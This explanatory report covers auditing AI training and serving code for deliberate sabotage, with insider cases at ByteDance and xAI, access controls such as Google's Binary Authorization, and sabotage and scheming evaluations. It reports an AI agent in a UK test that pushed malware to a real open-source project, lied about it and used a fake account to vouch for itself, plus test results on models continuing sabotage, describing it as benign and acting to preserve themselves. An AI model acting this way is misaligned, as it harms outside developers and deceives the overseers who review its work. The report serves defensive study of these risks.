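# Auditing AI training and deployment code for deliberate sabotage

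## What code trains and serves an AI system, and what would count as sabotage?

Ordinary software produces and runs large AI models. Some programs collect and filter the text a model learns from, others run the training and score the results, and others serve the finished model to users. Anyone who can change these programs can change the model or what its users receive from it. An audit for sabotage is a search of this software and its edit history for changes that someone deliberately made and hid. It draws on computer security, where reviewers have long read code for weaknesses, and on the study of insider threats, which are people who misuse their legitimate access.

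The software has two parts. The training stack prepares data, trains a model, scores its outputs during training and saves the result. The serving stack is the software, settings and standing instructions through which a trained model answers users.

Programmers keep source code in a codebase, a collection of files with a full editing history. A change, or commit, is one recorded edit of any size. On most projects, the author proposes a change in a pull request, which shows exactly which lines would be removed and added. In code review, someone else reads and approves the change before it joins the main copy. Almost every codebase also relies on dependencies, which are outside packages, often open source, that other people maintain and that have dependencies of their own. A build turns the codebase and its dependencies into the program that machines run. Because training takes weeks, the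 training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The model that reaches users is one of these checkpoints or a blend of several.

### One model from raw text to an answer

The companies with the most capable models publish little about their code, and many academic papers leave out the training stack or skip crucial details, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The example here therefore has to be an open model. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good choice because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs along with the finished models, the larger of which has 32 billion weights.

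The process began with a pool of about nine trillion tokens (word fragments) of cleaned text. The program datamap-rs processes the documents, and duplodocus removes duplicates. A separate repository holds the recipes that set how much of each kind of text goes into the final mix of about six trillion tokens. Nobody reads a mix of that size, so in practice the model learns from whatever the filtering code lets through.

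The program OLMo-core then runs the training loop. It feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts each next token, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Numerical libraries several layers down do the arithmetic. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) lists the layers under one typical installation: the general framework PyTorch, specialised code for the most computationally demanding step (FlashAttention), a language for writing programs that run on graphics chips (Triton), and the chip maker's own libraries. Nvidia's libraries are proprietary, so reviewers outside the company ordinarily cannot read their source code.

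All this ran on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics chips, and about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. On such a cluster, scheduling software assigns jobs to machines and restarts them after crashes. This software counts as part of the code that trains the system because it also determines which version of the training code runs and with which settings.

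The stage after this base training is post-training, for which Ettinger and colleagues used a codebase named Open Instruct. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Reward code determines the scores. For a mathematics problem, this can be a short program that compares the model's final answer with the known one. For open-ended conversation, another model usually assigns the score. Reward code is small compared with the libraries it relies on, but the model learns to do whatever that code rewards, including behavior rewarded by mistake.

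Evaluation code measures how well the model performs. Ai2's suite is OLMES, and a companion program, decon, removes test questions from the training data so that the model cannot score well from memory. The team also used evaluations in the middle of training, when it ran two parallel runs, merged the resulting models and had to decide which checkpoints to carry forward. A person who controlled the evaluation code could influence which checkpoints were kept, and could also hide faults elsewhere from the people most likely to notice them.

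The finished weights do nothing until an inference engine loads them. The most widely used open-source engine is vLLM, which *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) describes as the de facto industry standard. When a question arrives, the serving software combines it with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is normally hidden from users. A scheduler groups the request with other users' requests, the graphics chips compute the answer one token at a time, and further code turns the tokens back into text. According to Factory's *vLLM*, a machine-generated guide to the codebase, the engine contains about 290 separate model implementations and its own library of low-level chip code. Settings determine which checkpoint loads and how the engine samples tokens. System prompts and settings are often a few lines of plain text, and an organisation that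 reviews its code carefully may still let people edit them with much less review.

### How much code this is

Line counts give a rough idea of how much code an auditor would have to read, but they depend heavily on the tool and what it counts. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the Linux writer sk ran four counting tools on the same copy of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most AI clusters, and got totals almost three million lines apart. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) attributed the popular figure of 43 million to the tool cloc. In sk's test, that figure matched a plain count of every line in every file, while cloc with its default settings returned 40.4 million, including comments and blank lines.

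OpenNN's *Source lines of code* gives an exact line count for PyTorch's low-level core. OpenNN is a rival library, so its developers have an interest in making PyTorch look large, but the source names the directories counted and the tool used. Factory's *PyTorch overview* also covers the Python code, but it gives round numbers and doesn't name a tool. LMSYS's *Mini-SGLang* (2025) gives a line count for SGLang, an inference engine that does the same job as vLLM.

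| Component | Scope and method | Lines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel 7.2-rc1, 30 June 2026 | Every line of every file (wc -l) | 43.2 million | sk |
| Same copy | Code only, without comments and blank lines (cloc) | 30.5 million | sk |
| PyTorch 2.12.0 | C, C++ and graphics-chip code only; no Python, tests or third-party code (cloc) | 920,576 | OpenNN |
| PyTorch, July 2026 | Python, C++, headers and CUDA, without third-party code (tool not stated) | about 1.9 million, summed from rounded figures | Factory |
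| SGLang, December 2025 | Python (tool not stated) | nearly 300,000 | LMSYS |

These totals overstate how much an auditor would have to read with care. Most of the kernel is drivers for hardware that a given cluster does not contain, and the driver for AMD's graphics chips alone is about 6.35 million lines. Inference engines are similar. SGLang's developers wrote a compact version that keeps the main techniques in about 5,000 lines of Python, which one person could read in full. The rest of the large engine presumably supports more models, hardware and options, and few operators could give all of that up.

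The code also changes while the auditor is reading it. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026), written from inside the project, reports that vLLM merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, or 64 a day. Ai2 announced a redesigned training stack, Olmo-core 3, in October 2026, less than a year after the paper on Olmo 3. A project's behaviour can also change for reasons that its own change history does not record. Luu describes tests that passed on a Monday and crashed that Wednesday. The engineers read every change made in between and found nothing related, because the cause was a new version of a dependency, FlashInfer, that the build had installed automatically. The project now keeps a list that specifies the exact version of every package, including the dependencies of dependencies. This prevents silent upgrades but gives no assurance about what the listed versions contain.

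### What counts as sabotage

Sabotage is a deliberate, concealed change meant to make the system or the model do something its owners did not authorise. An engineer who mistypes a threshold has not committed sabotage, however much damage follows, because the change was accidental. Nor has a team that openly chooses a poor mix of data, since colleagues can see and dispute the decision. Both may still leave exactly the same code as sabotage would.

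*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, distinguishes two things a saboteur might want. One is to degrade a model, making it less intelligent or more expensive to run. The other is to subvert it, so that the model itself advances the attacker's interests. The report uses "sabotage" only for degradation, but the wider definition above covers both.

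Subversion varies in severity. A model might consistently favour one political side, which evaluators can discover by asking it many political questions. It might carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions chosen by whoever planted it. For example, a coding model could write insecure software whenever it recognises a government codebase. A model might also have a secret loyalty, pursuing an attacker's goals across all kinds of situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most severe threat in the long term, because such a model would also scheme to avoid discovery.

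Banerjee and Aarne's report concentrates on attacks that use poisoned training data. They call bugs planted in training infrastructure to slow AI development "quite plausible", particularly in an arms race between the United States and China, but leave them out of scope. Much of the harm they fear from poisoned data could still come through changes to the software that handles it. For example, they discuss an attacker who changes the code to let poisoned data in, by replacing a data filter with a less accurate one. They also discuss attackers who swap the finished weights for a doctored set, or swap the system prompt for one that contains a backdoor's trigger.

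They are fairly unconcerned about degradation because they expect monitoring and benchmarks to reveal it. Banerjee, in his own post on the same threats, is more cautious. He writes that an attack can hurt a model in real use without lowering its benchmark scores, and that even when a score drops, it may be hard to find out why. The experience of vLLM's engineers supports his caution. A change to the engine can pass every test and still produce wrong answers, while the server keeps running and returns replies that look normal. In May 2026 the project released a version with two serious faults that its tests had missed, and had to issue two emergency patches within days. One fault broke a model on certain hardware and the other made a model much slower. Both were conspicuous and nobody had tried to hide them, whereas a saboteur would presumably choose a fault that was harder to notice.

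Flaws in training code can also be hard to detect. Banerjee and Aarne point out that if someone adds random noise to a model's weights, its error jumps suddenly, and the jump stands out against the saved checkpoints. But a flaw that is present from the first day of training makes the whole error curve slightly worse without causing a jump, and that curve can only be compared with those of other runs, which differed in many other ways.

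An audit for sabotage differs from an ordinary security audit in the evidence it can rely on. Security auditors mostly look for places where an outsider could read data, run commands or take over a machine. They can often test a suspected flaw by attempting the break-in, and automated tools can find many flaws because the right input crashes the program. Sabotage of a training stack may produce neither a successful break-in nor a crash. If the reward code accepts certain wrong answers in one subject, for example, the run still finishes on schedule, and the model is a little worse at that subject than it might have been. No specification states how good it should have been. The auditor also can't check by repeating the run and comparing the results, because training does not normally give identical results twice. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle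 to rule out foul play.

Someone who plants such a flaw also wants it to look like a mistake, and real mistakes are common enough to make that plausible. The same correction removes the flaw either way. For a mistake, that correction and perhaps a new test are enough, but sabotage also casts suspicion on every other change by the same author and on every model trained while the flaw was in place. The code itself will rarely show whether the flaw was deliberate. Evidence of intent is more likely to come from elsewhere, such as who asked for the change and what else its author did that week.

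Banerjee's historical comparison is Stuxnet, a malicious program widely attributed to the United States and Israel that changed how Iranian centrifuges ran while showing their operators normal readings. He adds that few cases of states sabotaging each other's technology are known, possibly only because the successful ones stayed secret.

### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne list four kinds of attacker: states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. They judge states the most likely to act. They expect terrorist groups to rely on crude poisoning of public data, which makes these groups a minor concern for anyone reviewing code. They do not list criminals after money, since ransomware or stealing a model's weights pays better than corrupting the model.

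Employees have the simplest route to sabotage because the engineers and researchers who work on training already handle the data, code and weights, and know where monitoring is thin. Banerjee and Aarne name ideology, personal grievance and recruitment by a foreign service as motives. The threat of prosecution deters some people, but as far as the authors know, no court has yet tested whether American computer-crime law covers an employee who subverts a model through authorized access.

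An executive may never write code, but can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and pressure the people who conduct internal reviews. Banerjee and Aarne worry that an executive might use this influence to gain power. For example, a chief executive whose company had built a transformative system might want it to be loyal to him or her personally. Such a case is harder to define as sabotage, because the staff who carry out the order may believe that the company has authorised it. It still counts as sabotage because it is concealed from everyone else with a claim to decide, such as the board.

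An outside intruder has to acquire someone else's access. *AI Integrity* opens with a scenario in which Chinese operatives send deceptive messages to an AI company's engineers and steal their login details. Dependencies offer another way in that requires no contact with the company. More than 2,000 people have contributed to vLLM, and the packages it depends on have contributors of their own. A state intelligence service can use either method or recruit an employee, and it has far more money and patience than anyone else, as well as a stock of software flaws that nobody has yet made public. The main deterrent is the risk that the victim will identify it and retaliate.

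The newest possible author is an AI agent, a model that carries out programming tasks with some independence. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025. An agent can access whatever its account can, which at an AI company may include the code that trains its successor. Banerjee and Aarne worry that an agent whose training had given it goals its developers never intended might tamper with that code to pass the goals on, and they treat this as a near-term threat. A human attacker who had subverted the underlying model could also use the agent to introduce flaws, which would then appear wherever programmers used the agent. In both cases, the change might be recorded under the name of an engineer who had accepted the agent's draft in good faith.

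## Has anyone sabotaged an AI codebase, and how was it discovered?

Few cases are public. One company accuses an intern of tampering with its training code. Another says that employees twice changed its chatbot's system prompt without permission. In a government test, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. No court is known to have ruled on any of these cases, and for most of them the only detailed account comes from the organisation whose system was changed or that ran the test.

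### An intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, fired an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with the training of a model. It confirmed the dismissal in October, after rumours spread on Chinese social media. Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* describes an internal disciplinary notice from that November. According to the notice, the intern, surnamed Tian, tampered with code to disrupt a research project's training work because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. TechNode dates the alleged tampering to June and July 2024 and places the project in ByteDance's commercialisation technology team. The company says the incident did not affect its official projects or other business.

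Tian repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigation, according to Southern Metropolis Daily, which cited an unnamed source inside ByteDance. The company reported him to his university and to two Chinese anti-fraud alliances, then sued him in the Haidian District Court in Beijing. It demanded 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Neither the court nor the parties appear to have announced an outcome, so the accusation remains unproven.

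The rumours described a much larger loss, with more than 8,000 graphics chips affected and damage in the millions or tens of millions of dollars. Mo and Goh (2024) reported for Reuters that ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated". *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) still gave the damage as $10 million in its headline, about nine times what ByteDance later claimed in court. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought ByteDance's court claim was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. It may leave out the cost of delayed research, which is harder to price.

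ByteDance appears not to have published which files changed, whether anyone else had approved the changes, or what first made the team suspicious, all of which an auditor would want to know. The description that Mo and Goh relay from an internal memo is limited to "code manipulation and unauthorized modifications".

Tian, the accused, was also a successful researcher. In December 2024, while the lawsuit was pending, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, gave an award to an image-generation paper with Tian as first author, as Yicai Global's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins global AI paper award* reported. The paper came from ByteDance's commercial technology department and Peking University. The award has no bearing on whether he did what the company alleges. But if he did, a company that monitored only its weakest or least committed staff would have missed him.

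### Two changes to Grok's instructions

The incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, involved the serving stack. Both were edits to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok.

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network. In the reasoning displayed with its answer, they found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who led its engineering, confirmed on X that the instruction was real. He said that an employee who had worked at OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that the company removed it as soon as users pointed it out. He also said that Musk was not involved.

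On that account, the change was unauthorised but barely concealed, since xAI deliberately let users see Grok's instructions. It was therefore probably not sabotage. The incident is still relevant to xAI's controls, because one employee could apparently change what Grok told all its users about the company's owner without needing anyone else's approval.

The May incident comes closer to sabotage. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on X to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours and posted screenshots. The next day, xAI said that someone had modified the prompt of Grok's reply bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a code review process for prompt changes by then, and said this change had circumvented it. It did not name the person,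 give a motive or explain how the change got past review. Outsiders have no evidence beyond xAI's statement that the change was unauthorised.

xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, so that anyone could inspect each change. It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The prompts did appear on GitHub, but the other two measures are internal, and xAI has not offered evidence that would let outsiders judge them.

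Publishing the prompt lets many volunteers review it, and both incidents suggest that they would do so quickly. But they can only review what the company publishes, and they cannot tell from the text alone whether it matches the prompt in use. The bot's behaviour also depends on more than the prompt. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, and xAI blamed an update that had been live for about 16 hours and affected code upstream of the model. xAI did not describe that update as unauthorised, and a reader of the May prompt could not have predicted it.

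### A malicious pull request from an AI agent

In the best-documented case, an AI agent used a pull request to target an ordinary open-source project. A saboteur could target an AI codebase the same way.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 19 unsanctioned actions that the models took on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected partners, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that the developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity.

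In the most serious sequence, the agent had to retrieve protected data from the simulated network. While searching for a way in, it found a real developer whose email domain also appeared in the test network's records, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. It mistakenly concluded that infecting his project, myNetwork, would give it control of the target machine. It then opened a pull request that looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained a dropper, a small program that installs other malware.

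AISI's summary credits a human maintainer with catching the code and refusing it. SC Media, relaying a Reuters interview, gives more of the credit to Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas and a bystander, who publicly warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied it. It then replaced the malicious part with a new variant while claiming to have corrected an accident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and used a second fake account to vouch for the code as an independent reviewer. Demir told Reuters that the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He confirmed it by running the code in an isolated environment, with Claude helping him evaluate it, and the maintainer closed the pull request. The attack lasted about 34.5 hours, according to a timeline from AISI's technical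 report that Willison (2026) describes.

Even the careful test carried some risk, because the agent briefly gained access to the student's isolated environment while he ran its code. The apparent second opinion also nearly worked, since a project that counts approvals without knowing who is behind the accounts could have mistaken the agent's own endorsement for independent review.

AISI discovered the incident separately on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The alert came from general network monitoring, and AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

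What the agent understood is still disputed. At one point it wrote in its reasoning that GitHub was "genuinely real", but it appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis on 23 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that faulty instructions had told the model that the intended solution was off limits, which made the task close to impossible within the rules. The faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour, because the agent also broke the rules in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in follow-up tests, the model often continued after being told that its targets were real people with no connection to the exercise, and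 after acknowledging that it might harm them.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in an incident of its own, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Investigators may have a running record of an agent's thoughts, which they rarely have for a human saboteur, but these two incidents suggest that they should check that record against what the agent did and could see.

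### How often AI agents sabotage their work

Single incidents can't establish how common this behaviour is. Two research groups tried to measure it in 2026 by giving models simulated work and counting how often they misbehaved.

AISI studied whether models would sabotage AI safety research, where sabotage could make future models more dangerous without anyone noticing. Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four Claude models in Claude Code as research agents inside a simulated AI company. AISI's summary, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, reports 297 scenarios, which differed in the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the results threatened to replace the model being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that comparing safety research with general research, and then removing the threat of replacement, shows which of these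 features changes a model's behaviour.

In the main test, each of the four models had to complete a whole task alone, with opportunities to undermine it. AI graders read the transcripts, and people checked what the graders flagged. The researchers found no sabotage and attributed every apparent case to grader error. All the models sometimes left tasks partly finished. The researchers did not count this as sabotage, though someone reading the code might struggle to tell unfinished work from deliberately weak work.

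The other test started from sabotage already under way. A separate model wrote realistic records of an agent undermining a project. The researchers cut these off at various points and gave them to the tested model as its own history, and the model could then continue the sabotage or correct the damage. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and zero for a preview version of Opus 4.7.

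When Mythos Preview continued sabotage after a history that included explicit reasoning about the sabotage, it presented its work as benign in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The 65% figure is more useful for code review than the 7%, because it shows that an agent's own description of a change, often the first thing a reviewer reads, is weak evidence of what the change does.

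*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), Google DeepMind's study, tested Gemini models in scenarios that gave them an incentive to sabotage. Both studies build on Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor simulates a situation from a short description, including the user's messages and the files the model opens. Across 17 scenarios, Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs. The rate rose to as much as 8% when the auditor was set up to probe them adversarially, according to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the team's own account.

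Lindner and colleagues attribute many of these cases to overeagerness, where the models played a role too enthusiastically or pursued the assigned goal too hard. An investigating agent then changed one detail at a time to find what had triggered the behaviour. In one scenario, Gemini summarised a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing Gemini, and it misbehaved to preserve itself in 6.2% of runs. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut this to 0.2%. Removing phrases that called the model "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment" reduced it further. Across the study, sabotage tended to fall close to zero when scenarios were more realistic and contained fewer nudges.

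The 2–3% may mostly measure how models respond to dramatic prompts. A researcher on the project objected, in the discussion under the team's post, that a model whose conduct depends so heavily on trigger phrases is misaligned in practice, because nobody will manage to keep all such phrases out of its work. Real codebases do contain comments about shutting systems down and replacing models, particularly at AI companies. The objection seems right, although the danger it describes is sporadic and hard to predict, unlike the danger from a model with a steady plan.

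None of these percentages estimates the share of an agent's real changes that would be sabotage. The Gram scenarios offered a motive and an opportunity for sabotage, while most programming tasks offer neither. AISI's 7% applies only once sabotage has begun, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent would start. The average depends largely on which scenarios and models the researchers chose.

A result of zero across the 297 scenarios is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. That is the upper limit at 95% confidence, using a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) and counting each scenario as one independent trial. Running the same scenarios more often would lower the limit only for those scenarios. A rate far below 1% could still matter because agents now write so much code. If agents wrote all 64 of vLLM's daily changes and sabotaged one in 10,000, the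 project would receive a malicious change about every five months.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When asked, all four Claude models could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from records of real use. Opus 4.7 had the best score on continuing sabotage, zero, but it also showed the most unprompted awareness of being tested, which makes that score harder to interpret. The DeepMind team said AISI's method probably gives an upper bound on how well models recognise tests, because a model told to look for a test will spot one more easily. When Gemini recognised a test, it usually behaved more safely, but sometimes it decided that the test was measuring its ability to deceive, and tried to deceive.

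One remedy is to test agents on real code. In a companion study, DeepMind gave Gemini coding tasks in the company's internal codebases for alignment research, without adding any flaws. In one task, the model reviewed a series of changes that included an upgrade to the monitor used to detect scheming. A model with hidden aims might have found an excuse to reverse that upgrade. Overall, the team judged that current Gemini models do not appear coherently misaligned, but that prompts can push them into sophisticated scheming.

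The July incident shows how much results can depend on the setting. In AISI's sabotage study, four Claude models did nothing similar unprompted. In its cyber test a few months later, Mythos 5 acted outside its instructions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. These results do not contradict each other, because the cyber test used a different model, with its cyber filters off and a task that called for attacking computers. When Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The replays compare the models reasonably well, but they start from a situation that had already led to an attack once.

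### How the cases came to light

| Case | Duration | What exposed it | Still unproven or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | June to July, according to the company | Not disclosed | Whether Tian did it |
| xAI, February 2025 | Not disclosed | Users read the instruction in Grok's displayed reasoning | Whether xAI's account is complete |
| xAI, May 2025 | Hours | Users saw off-topic political replies | Who did it, and why |
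| myNetwork, July 2026 | About 34.5 hours; never merged | A student examined the code; AISI separately noticed Tor traffic | Whether the agent understood that its targets were real |

The myNetwork case is the only one in which someone demonstrably caught the change before it took effect, and the student who caught it had no duty to look. At xAI, outsiders noticed what the chatbot Grok was saying, and the company then traced the cause to an edit. Outsiders can notice a change this way when its effects are visible and seem strange. Grok's remarks about South Africa stood out because they appeared under posts about baseball. If the same instruction had applied only to questions about South African politics, users might have argued for weeks about whether Grok was biased.

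Known cases therefore tend to be conspicuous ones that somebody chose, or was forced, to make public. ByteDance confirmed the dismissal about two months later, once rumours were circulating. A company that quietly removes a bad change and an employee has little reason to announce either. If owners discovered half of all incidents and disclosed half of those, four known cases would imply sixteen in total. If they discovered one in ten and disclosed one in ten of those, the total would be four hundred. Nobody knows the real proportions, and any count would be least likely to include the slow faults in training code that are hardest to notice.

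Searching old records can recover some of what is missing. After the July incident, AISI began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, and by early August it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts. It could do this because its test system had recorded each agent's actions step by step. For changes that people made, a company usually has only the edit history and any access logs it kept.

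## Who can change the code, and what do access controls prevent?

Investigators can consult access logs only if the company set up its systems to keep them. The controls that produce these logs also determine who can change the code. Most apply one of two principles. Least privilege gives each person or program only the access that its current task requires, which reduces the number of people who could make a given change. The two-person rule prevents anyone from putting a change into effect alone, so a saboteur has to deceive or recruit a colleague. Neither principle provides a way to tell whether a change is malicious.

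### One change on its way to a training run

Suppose an engineer wants to change the reward code that grades a model's answers to math problems. She signs in from a company laptop with a password and a physical security key. This check stops an outsider who has stolen only her password, but not the engineer herself or an intruder who already controls her laptop.

An engineer's account determines what code they can open and edit. Under least privilege, someone who works only on the serving stack can't edit the reward code. Permissions tend to accumulate as people change teams, so a company has to keep removing the ones they no longer need.

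Git, the program that most projects use to record code changes, accepts whatever author name a user types. Signing a change adds a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a private key can produce, which stops one person from submitting work under a colleague's name. Without signatures, an investigator who wants to know what else a suspect wrote can't fully trust the history.

The main copy of the code is usually a protected branch, which rejects direct edits and changes to its history. The engineer therefore has to open a pull request, which the system merges only if it meets certain conditions. One common condition is approval by a code owner, someone responsible for that part of the codebase. This stops her from relying on approval from a friend who has never worked on reward code. The approval should also lapse if she edits the pull request afterwards. These conditions ensure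 that a second person approves the change, but that person may not read it carefully.

The merged code then has to reach the cluster. Restricted deployment rights limit who can start a job that writes to the official checkpoints. Without that limit, the engineer could ignore the repository and run whatever version was on her laptop. An insider with deployment rights could still bypass the tests and run untrusted code, whether maliciously, by accident or because of a deadline, according to Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust*.

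A log records each of these steps. In a tamper-evident log, every entry includes a fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so altering an entry makes the later fingerprints wrong. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so a careful company keeps copies of the fingerprints on a separate system. Logging doesn't directly prevent anything, but it deters people who expect someone to read the log.

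The earlier steps protect a training run only if the cluster rejects code that has skipped them. xAI had a review process for prompt changes in May 2025, but the company said someone had bypassed it.

### What Google checks before a program may run

Borg assigns programs to machines in Google's data centres, and Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) checks whether a program may run there. Google (2019) first published an account of BAB as a protection against insider risk, which Google defines to include an outsider using an employee's stolen credentials. The details here come from Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Borg launches more than four billion containers a week, each holding a program and the files it needs, so the check has to be automatic.

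Most of Google's source code is in one repository. At least one engineer other than the author must approve each change, and the owners of the affected system must agree to it. A central build system, isolated from the employees who use it, then produces the program and a signed record of what went into it.

Each job on Borg runs under a service identity, which it uses to request data from other services. Only the employees responsible for a service can start jobs under its identity. When one of them submits a job, Borg's central controller checks with BAB whether the job meets the service's policy. If it does, the controller issues the cryptographic certificate that the job needs to prove its identity. If it doesn't, the job never starts, even though the employee was authorized to deploy, which closes the gap that Google Cloud describes.

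The default policy has three requirements. Staff must be able to trace the program to readable source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months. The code must come from a specified place in the official repository, which generally means someone has reviewed it. The settings supplied at launch must go through the same review as code. This last requirement would be especially useful for training, where one setting can direct a run to a different dataset without editing the code.

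Google allows looser policies for services that handle no sensitive data, and it has an override for emergencies.

| | Default policy | Looser policy | Emergency override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of code and settings | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Traceable source code | Required | Required, unless the policy turns BAB off | Log points to a snapshot of the code |
| Check at launch | Blocks a job that fails | Applies only the looser requirements | Does not block the job |
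| After launch | New check at least once a day | New check against the looser policy | New check at least once a day, plus immediate alerts to two teams |

A developer who uses the override must submit a justification, which goes into the log. The alerts go to Google's central security team and to the team that owns the service identity. The override exists because restoring a broken service comes first, and because BAB might fail and block legitimate work. The daily check will keep finding the unreviewed job, but it only notifies the owners, who have to deal with the job themselves.

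In an emergency, then, Google relies on quick detection, which is reasonable for a web service because engineers can replace bad code within hours. But if faulty reward code runs overnight during a training run, its effect stays in the weights after someone removes the code, and undoing it means returning to an earlier checkpoint. An AI company that copied Google's override would be wise to mark every checkpoint saved while unreviewed code was running.

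Google acknowledges other limits of BAB. It restricts what employees can do "while acting alone", so Google does not claim that it stops two who cooperate. When Google imports outside code, staff check that the import is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but they often can't apply the same review to every change that external developers made. The company gives no figures for how many jobs BAB blocks or how often staff use the override. The published account therefore shows how such a system can work, but it is only weak evidence of how much sabotage the system prevents.

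### Why research clusters are harder to lock down

Google says that some work doesn't lend itself to human review before deployment, "notably iterative development of machine learning code". It makes an exception for this work and uses alternative controls, which it does not describe. The looser policies could matter too, since they depend on whether a service can reach sensitive data. A training job might handle only public text and still determine how a model used by millions of people behaves.

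The exception exists because researchers learn by running many variants of an experiment, most of which fail and never join the main codebase. If 50 researchers each launched ten experiments a day and a colleague spent ten minutes reading each one, the reading would take about 83 hours a day, or full-time work for about ten people. Settings such as the learning rate or the mix of data may change every hour, often in response to results from minutes earlier. Teams may also share an account so that whoever is awake can restart a crashed run. The log then shows only the account, and investigators have to work out who was using it.

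*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard meant to protect AI companies from the most capable state attackers, proposes separating experiments from the systems that hold the most valuable models. Work that needs direct access to a model's weights, including training, happens in isolated areas called "Weight Enclaves". Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run there, and nobody can write code interactively. Elsewhere on the company's closed network, researchers and AI models can run experiments without a full human review, as long as the experiments stay in confined environments with few privileges.

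Requiring code to be reviewed and signed keeps unreviewed code out of the main run, but people may still make decisions about that run based on experiments that used unreviewed code. If someone tampers with an experiment comparing two data mixes, the worse mix may appear to win. Whoever adopts it will then be acting in good faith, and the change will be properly reviewed and signed.

In November 2026, The Indian Express carried a Reuters story about access to OpenAI's code. Five people familiar with the company said that it stored most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three people said that employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes used to stress-test new models, and that the company did not always test these changes for security problems. A security firm, Hacktron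 AI, said that in July three of its researchers had used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and had reached internal systems that included the repository.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains only part of its code and no model weights. It said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools and has taken steps to reduce the risk of attacks like Hacktron's. One of the unnamed sources said that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

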